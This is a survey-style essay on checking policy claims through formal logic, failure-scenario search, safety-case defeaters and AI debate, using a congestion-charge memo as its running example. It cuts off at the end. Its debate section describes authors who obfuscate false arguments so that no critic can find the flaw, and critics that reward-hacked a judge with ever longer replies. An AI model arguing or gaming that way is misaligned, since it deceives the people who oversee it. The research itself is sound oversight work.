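Even a perfect translation of the premises and the conclusion can leave out the argument that connects them. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Euclid's theorem that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid supposes that one side is longer, cuts it to the length of the other and derives a contradiction. A much shorter proof reflects the triangle onto itself. Lean accepts both proofs, but the shorter one provides no evidence that Euclid's reasoning is sound.

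The same could happen with the memo. If an automatic prover searched for any derivation of "the council should adopt the charge" from the premises, it might find one the analyst never used. The council would then have a valid derivation but not know whether the analyst's comparison with other cities was any good.

Mao and colleagues propose five conditions that a faithful formal proof must meet:

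- the translated pieces cover the whole text in order;
- each piece makes one assertion;
- the translation of each piece is faithful;
- the formal steps follow the order of the text;
- each cited result appears before the step that uses it.

Software can check coverage, order and citations, but human experts check whether each piece makes one assertion and is translated faithfully. In 127 blinded reviews, readers preferred proofs made this way to an earlier set of formal proofs in 62.2% of overall comparisons.

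The method also marked 52 gaps in Euclid's first three books, including two incorrect citations in the English edition. One passage divides a line in half but cites the proposition about dividing an angle. Similarly, a policy memo might cite a study of bus lanes to support a claim about charges, and this kind of step-by-step translation might reveal the mistake.

Mao and colleagues argue that complete faithfulness is impossible, because a formal proof has to include steps that the original omits. The steps omitted in Euclid are usually facts that every reader would grant, but the step omitted in a policy argument is often the one that people disagree about.

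### Claims in ordinary language

Much less work of this kind exists outside mathematics and software. The closest examples come from fact-checking. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis et al., 2026) reviewed 121 works on formal methods and related standards and found none that formally specifies how to turn a public claim into a checkable one. Systems that match new claims to old ones are common, but they have no stated criterion for when two claims are equivalent.

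Kekatos and colleagues list choices that make a claim checkable, including its scope, time period, population, measure and version of the data. "The charge will cut traffic" doesn't specify any of these. It might refer to every day or the average day, one year or five, all vehicles or only cars, the number of vehicles or the distance they travel, and the first published count or the revised one. With only two options for each choice, the sentence has 32 readings. Many of these don't imply each other, because the number of vehicles can fall while the distance they travel rises.

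### The memo as a graph

Suppose the council makes these choices and defines c as the percentage change in weekday car entries over the first twelve months. The memo's three claims then have simple translations:

- "will cut weekday car entries by at least 15%" becomes c ≤ −15;
- "will cut traffic" becomes c < 0;
- "can affect traffic" becomes "true", if it excludes no result.

The solver immediately ranks them, with the 15% claim at the top. No language model has to judge the order, because the difficult decisions were made in defining c.

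The frontiers are useful for a vaguer sentence, such as "the charge will significantly reduce traffic". Suppose it has two possible readings, the 15% claim and "will cut traffic". A fall of 15% or more would presumably count as significant, so the 15% claim is sufficient. It is also the weakest sufficient reading, because "will cut traffic" would allow a fall of only 0.1%. A significant reduction guarantees some fall, but not one of 15%. The ambiguity residue is therefore every fall of less than 15%.

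The four possible results for the charge now divide as follows:

| Result | "Will significantly reduce traffic" |
|---|---|
| Rise of 3% | wrong |
| Fall of 4% | disputed |
| Fall of 11% | disputed |
| Fall of 20% | right |

The analyst could claim success after three of the four results. This check needs no knowledge of what the charge will do, and it gives the council a reason to ask what "significantly" means before it votes. The ordering is still needed to detect weak claims, because the residue shows only vagueness. "Can affect traffic", for example, is empty but has no disputed results.

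Suppose a rival memo proposes more buses and forecasts that bus trips will rise by at least 10%. Car entries could fall by 20% with no change in bus trips, and bus trips could rise by 12% with no change in car entries, so neither forecast implies the other. The graph therefore has no arrow between them, and the two searches cannot compare them. Acar and Goldweber mention a technique called anti-unification, which finds the pattern that two formulas share and marks where they differ. Here it could show that both memos predict a minimum change in some quantity, but the quantities and amounts differ. This would help a council see what it is choosing between, but it would not rank the memos.

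An extra premise can create an order. If the council assumes that enough drivers would switch to buses, a 15% fall in car entries might imply a 10% rise in bus trips. But the ranking would then depend on that assumption, which whoever wrote the bus memo could reject. Even if everyone accepted it, the order would show only which forecast was stronger. The council might still prefer buses because they cost less or because the bus forecast was more likely to be right. The council also cannot add up the true and false consequences of each memo, for the reason Tichý and Miller found.

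### Borderline cases

The definition of c removes the vagueness from "traffic", but a word like "significantly" has no exact boundary, which could cause trouble for a method that proceeds in small steps. For example, a pool might contain separate formulas for a fall of at least 15%, 14%, 13% and so on down to any fall at all. An oracle that has accepted 15% as significant may also accept 14% because the difference is so small. If this happens at every step, the search ends by accepting that any fall is significant.

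Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into something else. Acar and Goldweber's proof of safety does not help, because it assumes that each step is either right or wrong. However, the graph also has a direct arrow from "at least 15%" to "any fall", which an oracle would probably reject. The contradiction would show the council that the word was vague. The council could then set a threshold, but that would replace the analyst's claim with a more precise one.

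### Premises that nobody wrote down

The memo argues that this charge will cut car entries here because a similar one cut them by 11% elsewhere. The conclusion does not follow from that premise alone, so a translator has to add another. The weakest one that makes the argument valid is "if a similar charge cut car entries there, this one will cut them here". This has the same form as a residual, and a premise of this form can make any argument valid, even one that derives next year's rainfall from this year's bus fares.

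A translator could choose a more informative premise, such as "cities with similar public transport respond similarly to charges". A critic can examine that by comparing the two cities' rail and bus networks. But it is a stronger claim than the analyst made, and the analyst might have had a different similarity in mind. If the translator doesn't mark the premise as an addition, the council may think the solver has confirmed the analyst's reasoning, when it has confirmed only that the conclusion follows from the premises, including the added one.

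This makes a list of the added premises more useful than a verdict that the argument is valid. Almost any argument can be made valid by adding premises, and the council could see from the list how much had to be added to this one. The experiments by Feng and colleagues suggest that current models would often need prompting to produce such a list, because they tend not to detect when they are making an assumption.

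### What "probably" does to a proof

Policy arguments rarely claim certainty, and classical logic has no operator for "probably". If the word means a probability above 50%, some claims can still be ranked by strength. For example, "car entries will probably fall by at least 15%" still implies "car entries will probably fall", because any fall of at least 15% is a fall.

But probable claims do not combine as certain ones do. Suppose the charge has a 70% chance of cutting traffic and a 70% chance of covering its costs. The chance that it does both could be as low as 40%, so each outcome can be probable when the two together are not.

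Even the simple ordering can fail when a word stands for a range, as "likely" does in the US intelligence standards (55% to 80%). A fall of at least 15% might have a probability of 60%, which is "likely", while a fall of any size has a probability of 95%, which is above that range. The ordering holds if "likely" means "at least 55%".

Once someone writes the probabilities as numbers, these cases become ordinary inequalities that a solver can handle. The difficulty is getting the numbers, because an analyst who wrote "probably" may not have had one in mind.

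A deeper mismatch is that adding a premise never removes a conclusion in classical logic, but often does in ordinary reasoning. For example, the 11% fall elsewhere supports the charge until the council learns that the other city opened a rail line in the same year. Logicians have developed systems in which new information can cancel a conclusion, but a translator who uses one must decide which facts would count against the analyst's argument and how strongly. The council wanted the analysis to provide much of that judgment.

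### Whether independent translators agree

The most direct test would be to have several people and several language models separately translate the same policy argument into logic. Their formulas would probably use different variables, so a solver could not compare them directly. But within each translation, the solver could determine whether each claim in the argument is stronger than, weaker than, equivalent to or incomparable with each of the others. Researchers could then compare these results across translations, since they refer to the same English sentences.

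An argument with ten claims has 45 pairs of claims. Most pairs would probably be incomparable, so the translators would appear to agree more than they do. If two translators each called 90% of pairs incomparable at random, they would agree on at least 81% of the pairs. A better measure would use only the pairs that at least one translator ordered. The test should also include versions of the argument with a premise reversed, to check whether the translators correct the reversal without saying so.

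None of the studies described here ran this test on a policy argument. In the AWS experiment, all ten formulas were equivalent for 44 of the 64 rules, though one model wrote all ten using a fixed list of settings. When the researchers asked for ten distinct formulas in the larger study, all ten were equivalent for only 24 of 176 statements. Agreement among one model's formulas shows that its answers are consistent, but they could all be wrong in the same way.

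If independent translators ordered most of the pairs the same way, that would be strong evidence that entailment ordering extends to policy arguments. If they disagreed mainly about a few terms such as "traffic", a council could make the method work by defining those terms before it commissioned the memo. If they still disagreed, a solver's ranking would depend on who did the translation and would be no more reliable than that person's own judgement of which claim was stronger.

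## Whether policies and designs can be refuted by searching for scenarios

Ranking claims by strength doesn't show whether any of them is true. One way to test a claim is to look for a counterexample. A tester can run a program on an input, and anyone can see if the output is wrong. A critic of a congestion charge can describe a future in which it fails, but nobody can run the city for a year in advance to check. How much weight the scenario deserves depends on what produced it. An engineer with a good simulator can compute what would happen. A policy analyst may have a model whose assumptions people dispute, and many policy memos include no model.

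### Designs with a simulator

Airliners carry collision avoidance systems, which tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searched for the most likely ways that prototypes of a new system, ACAS X, could fail. It focused on likely failures because it is easy to invent one that no system could prevent, such as another pilot suddenly accelerating into your path.

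Their method treats the environment as an opponent. At each time step, a learning algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as how the pilots steer, and the simulator works out what happens next. The algorithm receives these rewards:

- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the simulation ends in a failure;
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the distance by which the aircraft missed each other;
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step, where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in situation s.

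The penalty d guides the search towards near misses. The logarithms add up to the log probability of the whole sequence, so the algorithm ranks likely failures above unlikely ones. For example, it ranks a failure that needs two disturbances, each with a probability of 10%, above one that needs a single disturbance with a probability of 0.1%.

The search found a failure in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. A failure meant that the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Lee and colleagues gave random sampling the same computing time, and it found none.

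Failures of this kind are strong evidence because anyone with the simulator can replay them and trace the cause. In some encounters with three aircraft, all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation from one another. The developers confirmed that this was a known problem.

People still had to judge which failures mattered. Some required a pilot to begin by steering against the system's instruction. Others required sudden, aggressive manoeuvres. Lee and colleagues thought these were even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots get an early warning that the simulator left out. A search that finds no failure also doesn't prove that the design is safe.

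A variant of the method looks for encounters in which one system fails and another does not. Starting from 2,700 encounters, it found 28 paths on which ACAS X failed and the older system, TCAS, succeeded, and 39 on which the reverse happened. This comparison leaves out situations in which both systems would fail.

### Policies with a contested model

Policy analysts seldom agree on a probability for each disturbance. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes proposed choosing near-term actions that work acceptably across a vast range of plausible futures, instead of predicting which future will occur. This approach is called robust decision making.

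*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making as running the usual analysis backwards. Participants first agree on their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then run a proposed plan through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They use statistics to find the conditions that distinguish the plan's failures from its successes, a step called *scenario discovery*. The participants can then revise the plan or decide that a revision isn't worth the cost.

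One case involved a water agency in Southern California whose long-range plan had ignored climate change. Analysts ran the plan in 200 sampled futures, and it failed in about 120 of them. The agency counted a future as a failure if the total cost was at least 20% above its best estimate. Six factors varied between the futures, but high costs arose only when three occurred together:

- rainfall fell by at least 10%;
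- the amount of rain that reached underground supplies fell by at least 3%;
- climate change affected imported water more than expected.

Adding a check every five years for a growing gap between supply and demand reduced the same plan's failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and storage, and this version failed in 25 scenarios.

Analysts judge a region of assumptions by how simple it is to describe and by two ratios:

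coverage = failures inside the region ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the region ÷ all cases inside the region

*Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) explains that a wider region usually has higher coverage but lower density, because it also includes more cases where the policy works.

The trade-off is visible in data that Bryant and Lempert published in 2010, which EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* uses as a worked example. The data come from 882 runs of an energy model with nine uncertain factors, and the aim is to explain 89 cases of interest. The algorithm proposes regions that restrict different numbers of factors:

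| Factors restricted | Cases in region | Cases of interest in region | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 45 | 45 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Four | 87 | 67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Three | 95 | 68 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

In the three-factor region, biomass is scarce, the fallback supply is expensive, and demand responds little to price. The usual algorithm tends to overfit (*A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, 2018), so analysts repeat it on resampled data. These three factors appeared in all ten repetitions.

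A failure found this way is less conclusive than a simulated near-collision, because a critic can reject the model or the range of assumptions. But the search can show which assumption a dispute depends on. In 2007 the US Congress debated renewing a law that backed insurance against terrorism. Lempert and colleagues report that two of 17 uncertain factors largely determined whether the law saved taxpayers money. These were the likelihood of a large attack and how much a future Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay nothing and concluded that the law would be costly. Almost any other assumption about those payments reversed that conclusion.

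### The congestion charge in twenty futures

Suppose the analyst who wrote the congestion-charge memo has a very simple model. Let w be the growth in car trips if employers end remote work, and r the share of trips that the charge removes. The change in car entries is then

c = (1 + w)(1 − r) − 1

The table shows c for twenty combinations, with the futures in which traffic rises in bold.

| | w = 0% | w = 5% | w = 10% | w = 15% | w = 20% |
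|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 5% | −5.0% | −0.3% | **+4.5%** | **+9.3%** | **+14.0%** |
| r = 10% | −10.0% | −5.5% | −1.0% | **+3.5%** | **+8.0%** |
| r = 15% | −15.0% | −10.8% | −6.5% | −2.3% | **+2.0%** |
| r = 20% | −20.0% | −16.0% | −12.0% | −8.0% | −4.0% |

"Will cut traffic" fails in 6 of the 20 futures. The region "w is at least 15%" contains 5 of those 6 failures, a coverage of 83%, and 8 futures in total, a density of 63%. Adding "and r is at most 10%" raises the density to 100% but lowers the coverage to 67%.

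In the model, if the charge removes 11% of trips, traffic rises once the end of remote work adds more than about 12%. A critic could dispute even this small model, because it assumes that the charge deters the same share of new trips as old ones. People whose employers require them to come in may have less choice about travelling.

### Arguments that a system is safe

Without a model, whoever writes a scenario has to supply both the events and their consequences. In the aircraft simulator, Lee and colleagues' algorithm selected how the pilots steered, but the simulator computed whether the aircraft came too close to each other. A critic who writes a scenario in which remote work ends and traffic rises has supplied both the event and its consequence.

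Safety engineers have experience with such challenges. They often write an *assurance case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system will be safe in its intended use. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt one of its claims. For example, the case for a small drone might include the claim that the battery has enough charge for the mission. A defeater would be that the battery monitor may be inaccurate.

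Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, sorted defeaters from ten papers into seven categories. Three of the categories apply easily to the memo:

- **logical fallacies:** the memo treats another city as similar without showing that it is;
- **contextual defeaters:** the memo assumes that remote work will continue, and it ends;
- **evidence validity defeaters:** the other city counted its traffic during a school holiday.

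Of these three examples, only the end of remote work requires imagining a future. A critic can support the other two by citing a passage from the memo or a date in the records, so they are closer to the checkable witnesses that the mathematics contest required.

Finding defeaters by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. An early test, *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-3.5 on arguments about the drone's battery and the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. The model fully matched more than half of the defeaters human analysts had listed and missed fewer than 15%. It had trouble with defeaters that challenged an unstated assumption. It also proposed five realistic problems the analysts had overlooked, including birds attacking the drone, along with some far-fetched ones, such as budget constraints.

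Deciding which generated defeaters are good has proved harder. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2025) examines ratings of 172 defeaters that GPT-4 wrote for the collider and for a car's adaptive cruise control. Two reviewers had scored how well each defeater stated what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. Their agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they scored how well the cruise control defeaters explained why the flaw mattered, they gave the same score to 42 of 75, about as many as chance would produce.

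Rohlinger and colleagues then trained an automatic grader, mostly on the defeaters that the reviewers agreed about. On the remaining defeaters it scored 0.84 out of 1 overall, but only 0.43 to 0.69 against either reviewer alone. The overall figure appears to count a grade as correct if it matched either reviewer. This makes a high score easier to get, because when one reviewer gives a 1 and the other a 2, both grades count as correct. These results don't show that an automatic grader is better than people at recognising a serious objection, though it can be more consistent.

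### Who decides what is plausible

Nobody seems to have run the most relevant experiment, in which a language model writes scenarios where a specific policy fails and independent policy experts judge whether each failure is real. Two studies from 2026 come fairly close.

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) generated 8,356 scenarios about the risks of using AI agents at work. Workers rated 450 scenarios about their own occupations, averaging 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility. An LLM judge gave the full set an average of 4.81. The workers found the scenarios somewhat more useful than the judge did (3.70 against 3.38), and the two differed most on novelty. People who know a job seem to find most such scenarios believable. But the scenarios were about the risks of a technology, so nobody had to decide whether they refuted a claim.

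*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) evaluates policies by having a language model write a story in which AI causes harm, then rewrite it as if a proposed policy were in force. Another model, trained to match the scores of ordinary people, rates both versions for severity, scale and plausibility. The system drops a policy if its story scores below 3 out of 5 for plausibility, which happened less than 0.1% of the time. Either nearly all the stories were believable or the filter was too lenient, and we can't tell which from the dropout rate alone. A panel of the paper's authors, including experts in policy and law, judged whether the policies were viable, which is a different question from whether the stories were realistic.

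People also differ a lot in what they find plausible. In *Generation and annotation of item usage scenarios in e-commerce* (2025), annotators reviewed generated descriptions of how shoppers might use products. The most accepting annotator called 2.4% of them implausible, and the strictest 21.5%. I expect views about a city's future to differ at least as much.

Language models are also weak at judging plausibility when a finding is counter-intuitive. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) found that they systematically failed on such findings from published research in economics and social science. A council gains most from scenarios it would not have thought of, but a model that filters out implausible scenarios may discard those.

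Written scenarios may be more useful as leads for a better test. Detailed simulators take a lot of computation to run, so Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first look for failures in a cruder simulator, which greatly reduces the computation needed in the detailed one. Similarly, a council could use a language model to write a hundred scenarios and put the most worrying ones into the analyst's model. The question would then change from whether the end of remote work is plausible to whether it could add 12% to car trips. People could still disagree about that, but surveys of employers and office attendance records would help settle it.

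### What the end of remote work would refute

Suppose 100,000 cars enter the centre on a typical weekday. Employers then end remote work, which would raise the number to 120,000 without a charge. The charge removes 11% of those trips, leaving 106,800, which is still 6.8% more than before.

This scenario, however plausible, doesn't refute the forecast that the charge "will cut traffic", because the forecast is only about the future that actually occurs. One bad input is enough to refute a specification, since a specification covers every input that its precondition allows. A scenario can refute the claim that the charge is *certain* to cut traffic, and it can give the council a reason to be less confident in the forecast.

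If the scenario did occur, traffic would be higher than before the charge but 11% lower than it would have been without the charge. The analyst could still defend the memo, because "will cut traffic" could mean either comparison. A reader who took it to mean a drop from the level before the charge would think the memo was wrong, and the analyst could call that a careless reading.

Scenarios can help expose this kind of ambiguity. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), a language model writes difficult cases based on the differences between pairs of policies with similar goals. The cases tend to bring out details people interpret differently. The council could show its analyst the remote-work scenario before the vote and ask whether the memo would have been right. If the analyst says yes, the claim is about a city without the charge, which nobody will be able to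 observe.

The scenario is also a poor argument against the charge. The charge removes 13,200 cars a day in this future, compared with 11,000 if remote work continues, so the council might want it even more. A critic of the recommendation needs a future in which the charge does worse than the alternative, as in the comparison between ACAS X and TCAS. For example, drivers who avoid the centre might block a ring road that most of the city's buses use.

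### Claims that no scenario could refute

The same search can measure how informative a claim is. Across the twenty futures, "can affect traffic" fails in none, "will cut traffic" fails in 6, and "will cut car entries by at least 15%" fails in 17. If the futures have equal weight, the shares in which the claims fail are 0, 0.30 and 0.85. This share is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure cont, with futures in place of census results.

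A high count means different things for a plan and for a claim. The 120 failures gave the water agency a reason to change its plan, whereas 17 possible refutations show that a claim is informative but also risky. A council would like a claim that many futures could refute but few *likely* futures do, so it needs both figures.

Plausibility matters less when the aim is to detect empty claims. A critic can list very different futures that "can affect traffic" permits without anyone having to agree on how likely each one is. But plausibility still matters somewhat, because an analyst could write "the charge will not triple traffic", which excludes many futures that nobody was worried about. The council can prevent this by listing the futures it takes seriously before it sees the memo.

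### Surviving by adding conditions

An analyst can guard against this kind of attack by adding exceptions to the claim. After hearing the remote-work scenario, the analyst changes the claim to "will cut traffic unless remote work ends". A critic then describes a fall in fuel prices, and the analyst adds "or fuel becomes cheaper". The final version might be "will cut traffic unless other factors outweigh the charge", which rules out nothing, like the heavily qualified claims that Antony Flew criticised.

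If the council rewards memos only for surviving the search, it encourages analysts to add conditions such as "unless remote work ends." Suppose this condition means that the claim applies only when w is 5% or less. The revised claim then fails in none of the 20 futures, but it doesn't apply to 12 of them. The original claim applied to all 20 and failed in 6. Reporting both the number of failures and the number of futures covered shows that the claim has been narrowed, although an analyst could still add conditions about futures that are missing from the list.

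Counting failures in a model can also make a conditional claim look emptier than it is. "Will cut traffic if remote work stays the same" has no failures in the table because the formula guarantees a fall when w is 0. In the real city, traffic could rise anyway, perhaps because emptier roads attract new drivers, so the claim does exclude a possible outcome, but a critic has to look beyond the model to find it.

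A condition makes a memo more useful when people can check it without first seeing whether the forecast failed. The water agency learned which combination of changes would defeat its plan, and it could watch for a growing gap between supply and demand. Similarly, if a memo says a charge "will cut traffic unless the end of remote work adds more than 12% to car trips", the council could estimate that growth from office attendance. It could not check "unless other factors outweigh the charge" in this way, because the only sign that the condition applied would be that the forecast had failed.

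The council could also require the analyst to give a probability for each condition. If a forecast depends on three independent conditions, each with an 80% chance of holding, all three will hold only about 51% of the time. The analyst would then have to acknowledge a nearly 50% chance that the memo's forecast won't apply.

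## Whether critics help a judge who knows less

A council usually knows less about traffic than the analyst who writes its memo. It could hire a second expert to criticize the memo, but then it would have to decide which expert was right. AI safety researchers study the same problem because they expect that people will have to judge the work of AI systems that know more than their judges. They hope a dispute between two experts is easier to judge than one expert's work alone.

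In critique, the simplest arrangement, a critic reads an answer and replies once. In a debate, the author and the critic exchange arguments before a judge picks a winner. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems. They proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle problems far too hard for it to solve alone if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

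The judge saves effort because the dispute gets narrower. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a long piece of code. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, the system traces the function step by step, and they end up disagreeing about which version of a library is installed. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

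An argument about the memo might narrow in the same way. Suppose the critic blames a new rail line for the 11% fall in the other city, and the analyst replies that most of the fall came before the line opened. The council can settle that point by checking the line's opening date against monthly traffic counts.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Critics can help a judge who knows less only if they know where to look for errors. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which had appeared in experiments with debate. In this problem, an author can argue for a false claim in many steps so that nobody can efficiently find the wrong one.

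Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. Suppose a very large number is the product of two large primes, but the author claims that it is prime. The author divides the possible smaller factors into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. If the critic challenges a range, the author divides it into 100 smaller ranges and makes the same claim about those. A quick test shows both the author and the critic that the number is not prime, so they know one range contains a factor. But there is no known efficient way to find which one, so the critic loses despite being right.

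Something similar could happen with the memo if its forecast depends on forty plausible assumptions about fares, fuel, parking and so on, and past forecasts made with the same method were much too high. A critic would have good reason to doubt the new forecast but might not be able to say which assumption is wrong. If every objection needed a witness, as in the mathematics contest, the judge would have to reject this one and let the forecast stand.

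### Betting on the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the error. It works as follows:

1. The author states a conclusion, and the critic gives the probability that it is true.
2. The author breaks the conclusion into subclaims.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The author picks a subclaim and states whether the critic's probability for it is too high or too low.
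5. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that the judge can check directly.

Let p be the critic's probability for the subclaim that the judge finally checks, and let z be 1 if the judge finds it true and 0 otherwise. Let a be +1 if the author called p too low and −1 if the author called it too high. The author's reward is then

a × (z − p)

and the critic receives the opposite amount. Earlier rounds use the same formula to check whether the critic's probabilities are consistent with each other. The author also earns a starting reward if its answer agrees with a random draw from the critic's probability for the whole conclusion.

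In the prime number example, the critic can answer that exactly one of the 100 ranges contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to be the one. The conclusion then has a probability of 0, so the author gets no starting reward, while each subclaim has a probability of 99%. If the judge could check a range directly, and the author picked one at random and said 99% was too low, the author would gain 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and lose 0.99 in the other. The author's average gain would be zero, so the critic wins without finding the factor.

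Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average over many questions, a critic can use this method to stop any dishonest author from winning, using computation comparable to the author's. An honest author is guaranteed to win only under two further assumptions.

An argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about its subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. If a drug counts as effective when most studies favour it, and two-thirds of them do, the argument that it is effective has a ρ of 4. An argument with ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10, because each step adds its own chance of failure. If an argument has d levels of subclaims, the number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρᵈ. With three levels,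 ρᵈ is 64 for a ρ of 4 and 1,000 for a ρ of 10.

The proof assumes provability, meaning that some available author can answer every subclaim correctly. This is doubtful for the memo because some of its subclaims are predictions about how drivers will behave. The proof also assumes that the judge is right about the final subclaim, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to later work.

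If the only arguments for a true conclusion are unstable, the author loses, because the method cannot distinguish them from obfuscated arguments for a false conclusion. A council would therefore sometimes reject a good memo. An earlier version of the main theorem also defined stability incorrectly, which a later revision fixed.

Even without the theorem, a council could borrow the idea of asking critics for probabilities as well as specific errors. A critic who gave the forecast a 20% chance of being right and pointed to the method's past record would make a useful objection without identifying the faulty assumption.

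### When a critic improves the verdict

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. In each of five pairings, a stronger language model wrote an answer and also acted as the critic, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The critic could agree with the answer. They compared this with *consultancy*, in which the stronger model argues for its answer and no critic replies.

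They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The table shows how many points the critic added and in what share of their correct verdicts the judges worked through the problem themselves.

| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
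|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The gain for the largest Qwen model fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, but remained significant.

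Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in the successful pairings but not in the others. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking answers than at writing them, so that alone was not enough. With only five pairings, the conditions are more a plausible hypothesis than an established rule.

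In the successful pairings, one critique was as useful as a full debate. Removing the later exchanges left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. The main benefit was that the rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points. For a council, this suggests commissioning one independent review before paying for a long exchange between experts.

However, the judges in these pairings scored within three points of the critic. The council might have done about as well by accepting the critic's verdict. A separate judge is more valuable when the critic might mislead, and Elasky and colleagues did not train their critics to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained critics without a word limit. The critics wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length.

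These results are also limited to code and logic, where a critic can give an input that makes the program fail. Elasky and colleagues suggest that critics might expose hidden assumptions in open-ended work, but they did not test this. A council could find out whether a critic is better than the judge by testing both on old memos whose forecasts can now be checked.

Critics can also help by finding evidence. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier reading comprehension experiments, debate helped more when the debaters could quote a passage the judge couldn't see than when the judge could read it too. Councillors who have the traffic data but no time to read it are in much the same position as a judge who can't see the passage.

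### People who read debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used questions closer to those in a memo. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. In one pair, the true statement is that a supersonic aircraft that had an accident in 2000 was on a commercial flight, and the false one is that it was on a test flight.

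Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges were a range of language models and people without expertise in the subject. They chose a statement before and after the debate. In the consultancy version, one model argued for one statement, which might be the false one.

| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
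| People | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

All the changes after debate were statistically significant except Claude Sonnet 4's. The improvement among people is encouraging but less impressive than it looks. They started below 50%, so guessing at random would have produced about half of the gain. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people, which makes the final score of 57.6% hard to distinguish from guessing. Another group read the debates before discussing them, and its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%. That gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but it makes a real benefit more likely.

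People's confidence also helped predict whether they were right. Among those who read debates, judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. A council could therefore give more weight to confident judges and seek more evidence when nobody is confident. Discussing the debates afterwards did not make people noticeably more accurate.

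The language models probably knew many of the facts already, so a debate had less to add. Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to start from a false belief. In this condition, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Councillors often have firm views about a charge before they read anything, so it would be useful to know which judges a good argument can persuade.

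Rahman and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2025 on controversial claims. According to Carro and colleagues, people's accuracy improved less in that study, though it also started higher. The questions in both studies are closer to policy analysis than programming problems are, but the researchers still knew the correct answers.

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, each debater also had to defend a definite statement, so nobody could win by being vague. The answers that Elasky and colleagues studied had to be programs or completed puzzles. These experiments provide evidence that critics can help a judge recognise errors, but not that they can help one recognise an empty memo.

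### A critic who chooses the test

*RLAC* (2025) gives the critic a narrower job and takes the final decision away from the judge. The critic names the one criterion that an answer is most likely to fail, such as whether a date in a biography is correct or whether a program handles an unusual input. An outside *validator* checks only that criterion. The answer's author scores a point if the answer passes, and the critic scores one if it fails.

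Let s be the task, a the author's answer and c the criterion the critic names. R(s, a, c) is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Training aims for
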